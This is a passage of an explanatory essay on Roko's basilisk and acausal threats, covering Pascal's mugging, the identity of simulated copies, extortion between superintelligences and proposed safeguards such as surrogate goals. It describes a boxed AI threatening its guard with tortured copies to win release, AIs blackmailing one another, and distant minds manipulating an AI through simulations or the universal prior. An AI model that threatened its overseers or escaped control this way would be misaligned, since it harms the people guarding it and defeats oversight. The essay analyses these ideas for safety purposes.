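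People who worry about the basilisk often accept that it is very unlikely, but they fear the harm would be so great that it would be worth making sacrifices to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for centuries, mostly in connection with religion.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, whether or not anyone can prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his main argument as a table:

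| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Some finite result |
| Do not believe | Some finite result | Some finite result |

An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing in God has an infinite expected value, however unlikely God is to exist. Not believing has only a finite expected value.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. One can imagine a god who saves only people who don't believe in any god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master", the philosopher Michael Martin's idea of a god who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If each of these gods has some chance of existing, every option has infinite expected value,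 so the wager no longer favours one option over another.

Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this reply is too quick. He imagines someone drawing a marble from an urn that holds a million, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if the marble is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, yet anyone would choose the first. Duncan suggests treating the reward as an enormous finite number. The probabilities then affect the expected value, so a believer only has to show that her god is slightly more likely than the god who favours sceptics.

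Pascal's mugging uses only finite rewards. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal, who always chooses the highest expected value, hands over his wallet.

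Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the original version of the problem, describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if he is refused. Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager was easy to answer, because there are many possible gods and the infinite stakes cancel. But if the stakes are finite, the chances on each side may not cancel exactly, and any tiny difference could outweigh everything else. He worried about an AI that would act on such a calculation whatever the result, and he had no satisfactory solution.

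A reader asked Yudkowsky why paying the mugger should make the deaths less likely, not more. Another reader replied that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance. The mugger's words are therefore at least weak evidence of what he will do. With Roko's basilisk, no AI has said anything, and the people who describe its demand don't know its plans.

### Two rival AIs

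Suppose a person is considering two possible superintelligences. The first, A, would punish her unless she helped create it. The second, B, wants to exist instead of A and would punish her only if she helped A. She would lose 1 unit by helping A and 10,000 units from either punishment.

Let *a* be the chance that A exists and punishes her if she refuses, and *b* the chance that B exists and punishes her if she helps A. Refusing has an expected cost of 10,000 × *a*. Helping has an expected cost of 1 + 10,000 × *b*. Helping is therefore the better choice only if

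(*a* − *b*) × 10,000 > 1.

| *a* | *b* | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 1 | Help |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 101 | Refuse |
| 1% | 0.995% | 100 | 100.5 | Refuse |
| 1% | 0.98% | 100 | 99 | Help |
| 0.005% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |

When *a* and *b* are equal, the threats cancel, and she avoids the loss from helping by refusing. Helping becomes worthwhile once A's threat is more likely than B's by over 0.01 percentage points. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, a hundredth of that difference would be enough, and the best choice in the third row would change. She therefore has to be able to detect smaller differences as the punishment she imagines gets worse.

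Nobody can judge the behaviour of imaginary AIs that precisely. Duncan reaches a similar conclusion about gods. He thinks the Bible may offer very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians, while moral considerations slightly favour a god who rewards people for not believing without evidence. He does not think anyone can tell whether one of these gods is 0.001% more likely than the other, so the wager gives no definite answer.

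Not knowing which of two chances, A or B, is larger is different from knowing that they are equal. Someone forced to guess might say A is very slightly more likely. But such a small difference would come from her mood or the story she had read most recently, and a week later she might say B is more likely. By contrast, she would certainly have to give something up to help.

Giving in may also protect her less than the example assumes. Roko's AI might still punish a donor who gave less than it demanded, so someone who gave a tenth of her income would lose the money and remain a target. If her gift made the AI slightly more likely to exist, it could increase her risk.

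### Is a future AI less arbitrary than the mugger?

People who remain worried often object that Roko's AI is very different from a stranger with magic powers. Many researchers expect someone to build a superintelligence, perhaps within decades. Such an AI would probably prefer to exist, because it could do little to achieve its goals otherwise. It seems much less plausible that an AI would punish people for helping it, so perhaps nothing cancels the threat.

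The objection is right about the mugger, since a superintelligence would not need magic and its existence is more likely than one in 10 quadrillion. There is also a respectable case for ignoring hypotheses invented just to balance an argument. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) defends the wager by arguing that "cooked-up" gods can be left out of it.

But the rival AI in the example, B, is not contrived in this way, because it does not punish its own supporters. It wants to exist, just as A does, and has the same reason to discourage people from helping a competitor. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and helping one may leave another behind. So if A's threat is plausible because A wants to exist, B's is plausible for the same reason.

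The possible AIs would not all gain from the same help, which weakens the argument that they might all benefit if people built some superintelligence quickly, and so might cooperate to threaten anyone who did not help. An AI that only a slow and careful project would produce has no interest in people speeding up a careless one. Other possible AIs may care about people and oppose the threat. A worried donor would also have to work out what the alliance wanted from her.

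Another suggestion is that the basilisk stands out because so many people have heard of it. Its fame shows what people find memorable, but it is very weak evidence of what a superintelligence will do. A shared expectation can help people coordinate. If two friends without phones lose each other in a city, each might go to its most famous landmark. But that relies on both wanting to meet and each knowing roughly how the other thinks. People could also take the basilisk's fame as a warning to build something else.

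The probability *a* is much smaller than the probability of superintelligence, because the argument's other conditions must hold too. Even someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming can think those conditions very unlikely.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) explain why a threat like this can seem more convincing than it is. The mugger draws Pascal's attention to the remote possibility of a great reward if he pays. Pascal overlooks the equally remote possibility that another stranger will reward him for keeping his wallet. Once he notices it, he has no reason to think paying gives him better prospects. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request is itself evidence against his story, since anyone with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet.

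Hiller and Hasan would not dismiss every small risk. A short drive has a tiny chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the risk counts. The same test applies to predictions about AI. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, bases a mugging on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. Hiller and Hasan say their reply works against his mugger only if the tiny chances on each side balance.

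An AI is more realistic than a magician, but that does not settle the matter either way. To revive Roko's threat, someone would need a reason to think that helping lowers her total chance of punishment across all the AIs people might build. An AI's wish to exist is not such a reason, because rival AIs have the same wish.

### Putting a limit on stakes or ignoring tiny chances

Some philosophers would stop muggings by changing how people weigh extreme outcomes. One approach, bounded utility, caps how much any outcome can matter. Suppose Pascal values no reward at more than 1,000 times his wallet. If he thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, no promise can make it worth paying. In the example with A and B, if harm were capped at 1,000 units, helping would make sense only if the probabilities of the two threats differed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

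A ceiling on how much a harm can count makes a person nearly indifferent between very large harms. Suppose a harm of size *x* counts as 1,000 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/1,000)), so that small harms count almost in full and no harm counts for more than 1,000. A harm of 10,000 then counts as 999.95, and a harm of 20,000 as just under 1,000. Doubling the harm adds less than 0.05, so a person would do almost nothing to prevent the doubling. This is especially hard to accept if the harm falls on many people. It is also unclear where the ceiling should be, and someone who sets it to defeat the mugger may be choosing the conclusion before doing the calculation.

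The other approach is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. Most people do something like this in everyday life. But a risk can fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone describes it. For example, a one-in-1,000 risk of an accident over a year can be divided into more than 31 million risks, one for each second, of about one in 30 billion each. A person who ignores each of these ends up ignoring the whole year's risk, which she had good reason to take seriously.

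The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue objects to ignoring small chances as a rule. When Pascal worries that the mugger may knock him out, the mugger points out that the blow has only a minute chance of coming at any particular instant. Pascal steps back anyway, because moving away lowers his risk at every instant. Hiller and Hasan therefore reject the general rule, and discount a remote possibility only when a similar one on the other side balances it.

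Discounting small probabilities also causes problems when many people do it. If a million people each ignore a separate one-in-a-million danger, on average one of them is harmed. Discussing these problems in an interview, MacAskill said that every decision theory either implies that people should chase tiny probabilities of enormous value or has some other very counterintuitive result.

Neither method would reassure someone who thinks the basilisk has a 1% chance of harming her, or who accepts Roko's old estimate of 1 in 500. Neither chance is small enough to ignore. She would do better to ask where the estimate came from and whether giving in would lower the risk.

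### Would minds like this agree to leave people alone?

The rival AIs discussed so far only compete. Critch, who proved the theorem about FairBots with limited search, thinks that very capable minds would mostly work out shared rules of conduct instead, ones that others like them could also accept, even if they never met. He calls the result acausal normalcy.

Critch thinks acausal trade as usually pictured, with two civilisations simulating each other and striking a deal, is inefficient. A civilisation could do better by asking what many others would value, since all of them might then reward it. It could also refuse to deal with those that behave badly, as countries do with embargoes. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people have long tried to work out rules that anyone thinking carefully would support.

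Critch points to a short theorem called Payor's lemma, which shows how people could all support a rule without first knowing that the others would. Let *x* be the statement "everyone supports the rule". The lemma applies if everyone will support the rule when they can prove that "if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true".

1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true" holds trivially. So a proof of *x* could easily be turned into a proof of that longer statement.
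2. Everyone supports the rule once the longer statement has a proof. So if *x* has a proof, *x* is true.
3. The first two steps are themselves a proof of the longer statement, so everyone supports the rule.

The lemma shows how agreement can begin, but not what the agreement will be about. It would apply equally to a harsh rule if everyone were disposed to support that rule on the same terms. Critch's case against a basilisk therefore depends on which rules such minds would favour.

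His main suggestion is respect for boundaries, which he describes as interacting with whatever is on the other side only with its consent. Cells have membranes, people have skin and homes, and countries have borders. Living things could hardly exist without such boundaries, so he expects many kinds of minds to value them. The same rule would require a distant civilisation to get our consent before sending copies of itself into our world. An AI that used threats to interfere in people's lives would break this rule, and others might then refuse to cooperate with it.

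Critch does not argue for this at length, and he says he cannot fully answer which values would be shared. The conjecture is attractive, but we have no observations of distant civilisations to test it against.

A common reply is that the rules might not protect humans. They could be an agreement among superintelligences, for the benefit of those able to follow the reasoning and reciprocate. Superintelligences might no more seek human consent than people seek consent from bacteria before washing their hands. A very powerful AI might also gain little from an agreement with anyone weaker.

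An AI could have reasons to include weaker minds. It may not be the most powerful mind, and it might want more powerful minds to follow a rule that protects weaker ones. It could also be uncertain whether someone is simulating it. But these reasons may not outweigh what it would gain by ignoring people, and nobody knows how a superintelligence would compare the two.

Even if humans fall outside the agreement, an acausal threat is no more likely to work on them. On this view, people are left out because they cannot reason about such minds well enough to bargain with them. But someone who cannot do that also cannot predict whether an AI would punish her, so the AI has no reason to punish her in order to influence her. It might still harm her for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the land and energy that people use. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and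 obey these rules, and he still regards making AI safe as a priority.

### Would punishing a copy harm the original?

If someone died before the AI existed, the AI could punish only a copy of her, probably a computer simulation. Whether this would harm her depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have debated since at least John Locke in the 17th century. It also depends on whether a simulation can feel anything, which is also unresolved.

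On bodily views, a person is a living human body, or at least needs the same body or brain to survive. A simulation made after her death has neither her body nor her brain, so it is a different being, even if it remembers her childhood and answers to her name. Punishing it would be cruel, but it would not harm her. She might care what happens to it, as she would about any stranger, but then the threat would work through her concern for others, not for herself.

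On psychological views, a person continues to exist as long as her memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way. On some versions, the right way requires the same brain to keep working, which rules out a simulation. On others, any process that reliably preserves a person's mental life is enough, so a simulation based on a very detailed brain scan might count as the same person.

An AI built decades after a donor died would usually have no such scan. It might have her emails, photographs and purchase records, but these leave out most of what she thought and remembered. It could fill the gaps with plausible inventions, but those would not be her memories, and the copy would be a partly fictional character based on her records.

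The philosopher Bernard Williams raised another difficulty with copying in the 1950s. If an AI can make one copy of a person, it can make two. The copies are two distinct people, so they cannot both be the original, and there seems to be no reason to choose one over the other. Some defenders of psychological views conclude that the original person survives only if there is a single continuation. Parfit concluded instead that identity is not what matters. He thought that having her psychology continue in two later people could be about as good for her as ordinary survival, even though neither would be her.

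The view most favourable to Roko's argument is that a person is a pattern of information, like a piece of music that is the same piece whichever orchestra plays it. This view is popular among people who hope to live on by uploading their minds to computers. If it is correct, a perfect copy of someone is that person, no matter how long after her death it is made.

| View | What makes a later being the same person | Copy from a complete brain scan | Copy reconstructed from records |
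|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The same living body or brain | A different person | A different person |
| Psychological, requiring the same brain | A mental life that continues in that brain | A different person | A different person |
| Psychological, allowing other causes | A mental life that continues by any reliable route | Perhaps the same, if there is only one copy | Probably a different person |
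| Pattern | The same pattern of information | The same person | The same only if the reconstruction is accurate enough |

Philosophers tend to doubt that a person could survive as a simulation. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers on whether someone would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Slightly more than half of respondents thought the person would die, and a little over a quarter thought they would survive. Reconstructing someone from old records would preserve far less of them than emulating their brain.

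A person who accepts the pattern view also has to apply it to copies that are treated well. If a hostile AI could bring her back, so could a kind one, which might create many more copies and give them good lives. She would again have to compare rival AIs, and she knows no more about which will make copies than about which will make threats.

### Could someone already be the copy?

Stuart Armstrong's argument about copies depends on whether a person can tell that she is not a copy, regardless of whether a copy of her would be the same person.

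In his thought experiment, a guard watches an AI confined to a computer and can release it. The AI tells her that if she refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of her, each in exactly the situation she was in five minutes ago. Any copy that also refuses will suffer. The AI then asks how sure she is that she is outside the computer.

If there are *N* copies and one original, all having the same experiences, it seems reasonable for each to give herself a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of being the original. With a million copies, that is about one in a million. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this way of assigning probabilities in 2004. He argued that a villain who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

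The guard can question several parts of the AI's story. Copying her would require a detailed record of her brain, which a confined computer is unlikely to have, and enough computing power to run millions of conscious minds. The AI also says it will make the copies only if she refuses. By then it will have failed to get out, so carrying out the threat would be as pointless as it would be for Alice after Bob refuses to pay.

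If guards consistently refuse such threats, an AI that can predict their refusal has nothing to gain by threatening them. A guard could also switch the machine off whenever it made a threat. She has these options because she is dealing with an ordinary spoken threat from a machine she controls.

Roko's basilisk gives a person much less information. No machine has told her about any copies, so she must first estimate the probability *f* that a future AI will make them. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate her chance of being a copy from *f*. Under the self-indication assumption, she should regard a possible world as more likely if it contains more people in her situation. Her chance of being a copy is then *f* × *N* / (1 + *f* × *N*). Under a rival rule, the number of people in a possible world does not make that world more likely, and her chance of being a copy is at most *f*.

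| Chance that an AI makes copies | Copies it would make | Chance of being a copy, self-indication assumption | Chance of being a copy, rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| One in a million | 1 billion | 99.9% | 0.0001% |

The first rule would let her become almost certain that she is a copy just by imagining an AI that makes enough copies. This resembles Pascal's mugging, with a huge number of copies in place of a huge reward. Critics consider this a serious fault in the rule, because it would let someone become confident of a theory about the universe without looking at any evidence, as long as the theory implied enough people like her. But the rival rule also has odd consequences, and the dispute is unresolved.

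Even a simulated copy would not necessarily be in danger. An AI might simulate people to study history, test a prediction, or give them pleasant lives. Refusing would be dangerous only for copies made by an AI that punishes refusal, and a rival AI might punish its copies for giving in. The comparison between A and B would also apply inside the simulation.

The argument has one advantage over the earlier one about identity, because the AI would not need to reconstruct anybody. It could invent people who believe they are living in the 2020s and worrying about a future AI, and none of them could tell they were invented. But punishing invented people would help the AI exist only if real people in the 2020s had predicted the punishment and acted on that prediction. To predict it, real people would need to know the AI's policy, and they could not learn it by wondering whether they are simulated.

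## Could a superintelligent AI itself be moved by threats of this kind?

Two superintelligences might be able to work out each other's policies in detail, whereas a donor cannot read the code of an AI that does not exist yet. Wei Dai therefore worries more about threats against AIs than against people. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI probably can't extort humans acausally, but that argument relies on human ignorance and would no longer apply once AIs can model one another. He thinks the danger would remain whether or not those AIs shared human values.

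Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, reaches a similar conclusion from a friendlier starting point. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", his name for whatever powerful minds dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced alien civilisations or the makers of a simulation we live in. The host could influence places it cannot reach by basing its actions in the places it controls on its predictions of what happens elsewhere. Anyone who cares about what happens in those places then has a reason to do what the host wants.

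Humans know little about what the host wants and have little motivation to comply. A superintelligence could work out more about what the host wants and why it should comply, so Bostrom expects that building one would greatly increase the host's influence here. He mostly welcomes this because he hopes such minds will share norms. But a superintelligence that responds to distant rewards could also respond to distant threats.

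*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences would want and how much alien minds would think alike. The same objection applies to Wei Dai's worry. Nobody has observed two superintelligences predicting each other, and the theorems about FairBot and similar programs cover only very simple cases. They show that machines can have the kind of knowledge about each other that a donor lacks, but not that two superintelligences on opposite sides of a galaxy would have it.

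### People as the stake

An AI that cares about people can be threatened with harm to them. Suppose an AI called Guardian runs a region of space for the benefit of the people who live there. A second AI, Rival, controls a distant region and wants Guardian to spend, say, 10 units of its resources on a project that only Rival values.

1. Rival works out what kinds of AI civilisations tend to build and how an AI like Guardian would decide. Guardian does the same for AIs like Rival.
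2. Rival adopts a policy of creating people in its own region and treating them badly unless Guardian pays. Doing so would cost Rival 1 unit.
3. Guardian predicts this policy. It cares about people wherever they live, so it counts the harm as a loss of 40 units.
4. If Guardian gives in, it has 10 units less to spend on the people in its own region. If it refuses and Rival goes ahead, the people in Rival's region suffer.

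Neither AI has sent a message. The people in Guardian's region might never learn why they had become poorer.

An AI with other aims could do people more harm. Suppose Keeper cares only about preserving stars. It has left Earth alone because people have no effect on stars. Rival wants Earth cleared to make room for its project, and adopts a policy of breaking up stars in its own region unless Keeper clears Earth. Keeper values those stars at 40 units, and clearing Earth would take 0.1 units of effort.

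The arithmetic of mechanical blackmail applies to both cases. The threatener may mistake an agent that would refuse for one that would give in. Refusing is the better policy only if the probability of this mistake is lower than the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the threatened harm.

| Target | Its cost of giving in | Harm as it counts it | Refusing is better if Rival misjudges fewer than |
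|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 10 | 40 | 25% of refusers |
| Keeper | 0.1 | 40 | 0.25% of refusers |

Guardian should refuse even if Rival is a fairly poor predictor, but Keeper should refuse only if Rival is wrong about fewer than one refuser in 400. If Keeper gave in, nearly all the harm would fall on humans, and Keeper doesn't count that harm. It might therefore be easier to turn an AI with no ill will towards people against them than to rob an AI that cared about them.

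A superintelligent AI could also face threats from rivals that are nearby and communicate with it directly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect ordinary extortion among AI systems that act for people, for instance by hacking a system to restrict its resources. They point out that ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data on payment, and an AI might be able to make such promises. These threats involve contact, so they are not acausal, but a target that predicts the threatener well would face much the same choice as it would under an acausal threat.

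### Would a well-informed target give in?

If Guardian will predictably refuse, Rival has no reason to adopt its policy. But Rival might commit first, in a way Guardian can verify, and Guardian might then see that refusing is hopeless. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds both outcomes equally plausible at first sight, even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. Baumann does not know whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or targets.

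If only one side predicts well, the worse predictor may have the advantage. Suppose Guardian can predict Rival, but not vice versa. Guardian sees any commitment Rival makes and has to adapt to it, while Rival does not see Guardian's commitments and so does not respond to them. This is another way a more capable AI could lose a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first.

AIs might also have reasons not to make threats. Hammond and colleagues note that many AI agents will deal with near-copies of themselves, such as other agents running on the same model. An agent that uses evidential decision theory may hold back from an aggressive act because, if it went ahead, similar opponents would probably do the same to it.

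An agent that chooses policies could also reach this conclusion by asking what it would want before it knew whether it would be the threatener or the target. If the two roles are equally likely, then with Rival's numbers a successful threat moves 10 units from one side to the other, so its average value is zero. When a threat fails, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 40, for an average loss of 20.5. A policy of making threats is therefore a bad one if there is any chance of failure. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might keep to a policy of not making threats even after discovering that it was the stronger party. The argument works only for an agent whose choice is linked closely enough to the choices of those who might threaten it, so a mind built very differently from theirs would have less reason to refrain.

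Targets can also threaten back. In a variation on the Alice and Bob story, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it after she presses hers, punishing him costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. She then comes out ahead only if more than 71% of people like Bob pay, up from a third.

For Guardian, this would mean preparing to damage whatever Rival values. If deterrence failed, both harms would happen. Other AIs could also have trouble telling these preparations from plans to make threats, so an AI that armed itself to protect people might start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

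### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Rival's threats so far concern things elsewhere that the target cares about. A threatener could also exploit an AI's beliefs about where it is. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presents "anthropic capture" as a possible safeguard. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation could be controlled because it would behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

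Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, develops this into a detailed plan and traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The plan begins in a future where people have built a superintelligence that shares their values.

1. These people and their AI run many convincing simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence.
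2. In some of the simulations, an AI with other goals takes over.
3. If that AI promptly rewrites itself so that it will never harm the humans on its Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets.
4. If it harms the humans, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a computer to run on.

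Now suppose people fail in our world, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible takes over. It cannot tell whether it is real. Sparing the humans costs it one planet if it is, and gains it 10 if it is one of the simulated AIs. If *s* is the probability it gives to being in such a simulation, it should spare them when

10 × *s* > 1 − *s*,

which holds once *s* is above one in 11, or about 9%. The AI could still take the rest of the universe. By the time it was sure that it was real, it would already have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

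Soares argued against hopes of this kind before Matolcsi wrote. His main point is that an AI with a logical decision theory would reward people for building or releasing it only if doing so got it more of what it wants, not out of fellow feeling. For that to be the case, their earlier decision must have depended on whether it really would reward them. If people were just guessing when they released it, an AI that betrays them would be released just as one that keeps its word would be, and it would also keep the whole universe for itself.

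He also rejects simulations as a way round this. He argues that an AI could tell a simulation run on today's computers from reality, and that running simulations with resources the AI had left people would not work either. If the AI hands over half the universe and its simulated copies receive 1% of a universe as a reward, it ends up with at most 0.51 of a universe instead of the whole. If the simulators plan to make unhelpful copies worse off, they are making a threat, which Soares expects such an AI to ignore.

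Matolcsi accepts all of this but says it doesn't apply to his version. His simulators live in worlds where people succeeded, so they can give the AI more than they ask of it, and they would have far better computers than ours. But Soares had already discussed a similar plan in the comments on his own post, where he raised a harder objection, that there may be too few such worlds.

An AI that chooses policies would add up the planets it gains and loses across all the worlds in which its reasoning occurs, however many copies any one world contains. Let *w* be the share of worlds where people succeed. A policy of sparing humans costs the AI one planet in each of the other worlds, so people in each successful world must pay it more than (1 − *w*)/*w* planets in total:

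| Share of worlds where people succeed | Planets each successful world must pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| One in a million | About 1 million |
| One in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² |

Soares used the last figure as an illustration. If people were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, those who succeeded could hardly secure one star for those who failed, even by trading away everything they had. Someone's belief today that people have a 20% chance doesn't change this. The outcome with AI may already be nearly certain, although nobody yet knows which outcome it is, just as a student may give herself a 20% chance of having passed an exam that has already been marked.

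Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that poor. He also sees no reason to count only worlds that branch off from the present. Worlds that parted from ours 200 years ago might have handled the problem differently, and people there could reward the AI too. This is a fair reply, but the further back the worlds parted, the less their societies resemble ours and the harder it is for the AI to guess what they would reward.

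Soares also asked how the successful could know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another golden obelisks. Simulations mostly solve this problem, because the simulators can see which AI took over and let it use the planets as it likes. But they might not want to make the trade. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness would rather fill 10 planets with happy people than give them to a paperclip maker to save one planet. Matolcsi agrees that it is a bad trade by that standard. He would make it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he promises to give from his own share of the future if he has one.

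He denies that he is threatening anyone, since an AI that refuses could still retire to a computer. His terms are tougher for AIs that mainly want to survive. If such an AI hands power to a successor that shares human values, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it only leaves people alone, it has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it does neither, at most 25%. Whether these terms are a threat again depends on the baseline. The simulated AI would never have existed without the simulators, but once it exists, they plan to switch it off for refusing. An AI that had resolved to ignore threats might count these terms as a threat and refuse them despite the risk.

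Nothing in the mechanism favours humans. Rivals could also run simulations and give planets to AIs that clear Earth. Soares similarly asks why simulators would reward kindness to people and not, for instance, filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans would have at least as good a reason as anyone to simulate Earth at this moment. That seems right if simulators are only curious about their own past, but it is less convincing if some want to acquire other people's worlds, because those simulators would be most interested in the moment when an AI takes over.

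### Letting distant minds in

A decade before he wrote about the cosmic host, Bostrom considered deliberately making an AI open to outside influence. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), he describes a last resort, the "Hail Mary" of the title, for use if nobody can give a superintelligence humane goals in time. Its builders might make it want to follow the lead of alien AIs, hoping that some of those AIs care about the species that build superintelligences.

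One way to do this is to make the AI want something cheap that it can't supply by itself. Bostrom's example is a "cookie", some small structure such as a particular data file, which the AI wants alien AIs to make. An alien AI that guessed this would make the file, and in return our AI would give it some say over what happens here. Leaving out a tiny extra term, he gives the AI's overall goal as

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + *γ* × *U*₂).

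Here *U*₁ is the AI's success at its main goal, *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the file, and *γ* is how much the file matters. Suppose the main goal has gone wrong and the AI wants paperclips. It controls 100 billion galaxies, and *γ* is 0.1. If another 1% of alien AIs make the file, *U* rises by 0.1%, so the AI would give up about 100 million galaxies for it. Bostrom gives the figure as a billion, apparently by mistake. He then supposes that alien AIs obtain 1% of the galaxies on offer, that 1% of those AIs have any concern for people, and that this concern carries 1% of the weight among them. On the corrected figure, people would still get about 100 galaxies.

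This design limits threats because *U*₂ cannot fall below zero. An alien AI can withhold its file, but it cannot use files to leave our AI worse off than if there were no aliens. The design would still give influence to anyone who made the file, including AIs with no interest in people. Bostrom acknowledges that the plan needs acausal dealings to be generally cooperative, and he struggles to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Counting every superintelligence equally would let an alien AI gain influence by making copies of itself, while counting only those that arose independently would give it a reason to stop others from arising.

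Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an attack that needs no threat or reward. Suppose designers tell an AI to identify its programmers and do what they really want. A distant superintelligence runs 999 simulations of that AI for every real one. The AI can't tell whether it is real or simulated, so it concludes that it is almost certainly simulated, in which case the distant superintelligence controls what its programmers want. It then carries out those wishes, believing it is following its instructions. Yudkowsky would rather keep distant superintelligences from influencing an AI this way.

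He lists three conditions for this to happen. The AI must take such simulations seriously as a possible cause of what it senses. It must expect distant superintelligences to use a logical decision theory and to want something from our part of the universe. Its goals must also depend on what it believes about its surroundings, as they do for an AI told to serve whoever is typing.

The distant superintelligence would prefer our AI to believe in the simulations without having to run any. The same incentive to bluff undermines Roko's argument, but here the target may be able to detect a bluff. If our AI can distinguish a superintelligence that runs simulations from one that only seems likely to, running them becomes worthwhile. An AI too limited to tell the difference would be safer, provided it did not assume that the simulations were being run.

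Yudkowsky credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with noticing this problem. Christiano has developed a stranger version, which concerns an idealised method of prediction called the universal prior. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and predicts what comes next from a weighted average of their predictions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

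Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Suppose such beings work out that a predictor elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could make their universe output data that matches all the data the predictor has received, then change the output when a false prediction would benefit them.

They succeed if the programs that contain them outweigh the honest one. Christiano argues that this might happen because the honest program has to specify our physical laws and the exact place in our universe where the data comes from, which could take many bits. The beings can choose to imitate only data that feeds into important decisions, so the program describing their universe doesn't need to specify all of this. If that made it 20 bits shorter than the honest program, it would have about a million times the weight.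 An AI relying on the method might then believe whatever the beings wanted, including that disaster would follow unless it obeyed them.

No computer can run the universal prior exactly, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would use anything close to it. The beings would also have to learn a lot about the predictor and outcompete others trying the same thing. The argument is a more serious problem for attempts to define perfect reasoning than for any machine that people know how to build. But it shows that an AI could meet every formal standard of good prediction and still be open to manipulation by minds it had only inferred.

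### Proposed safeguards

In 2017, Baumann proposed surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats between AIs harmless if they occur. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies a version in which an AI cares about some harmless thing as much as about what it originally valued, so that a threatener can target that thing instead.

Guardian, for example, could come to dislike the existence of a certain meaningless data file as much as it dislikes the harm to people that Rival has in mind. Rival can then threaten to create the file:

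| | Rival threatens people | Rival threatens to create the file |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian gives in | Rival gains 10 | Rival gains 10 |
| Guardian refuses and Rival goes ahead | Rival loses 1, and people suffer | Rival loses 1 or less, and a file exists |

Rival does at least as well as before, so it has no reason to resist the change. By contrast, a commitment never to give in would leave Rival worse off and might provoke it to make a commitment of its own. Guardian's designers also don't need to know how strong its bargaining position is.

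Rival does have to believe that Guardian really cares about the file. If it suspects a trick, it will keep threatening people. If the two AIs never meet, Rival would also have to work out that the surrogate exists and what it is, and a meaningless file is hard to guess. Designers could encourage Rival to switch by making Guardian less willing to give in to threats against people. But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* warns that a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate would then face a target that behaves differently from how its designers would otherwise have wanted. In this case, people would suffer as a result.

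Even with a perfect surrogate goal, people in its region still lose the 10 units whenever Guardian gives in. Guardian might also spend resources preventing anyone from creating the file by accident. The surrogate also offers no protection against an AI that wants to harm people for its own sake.

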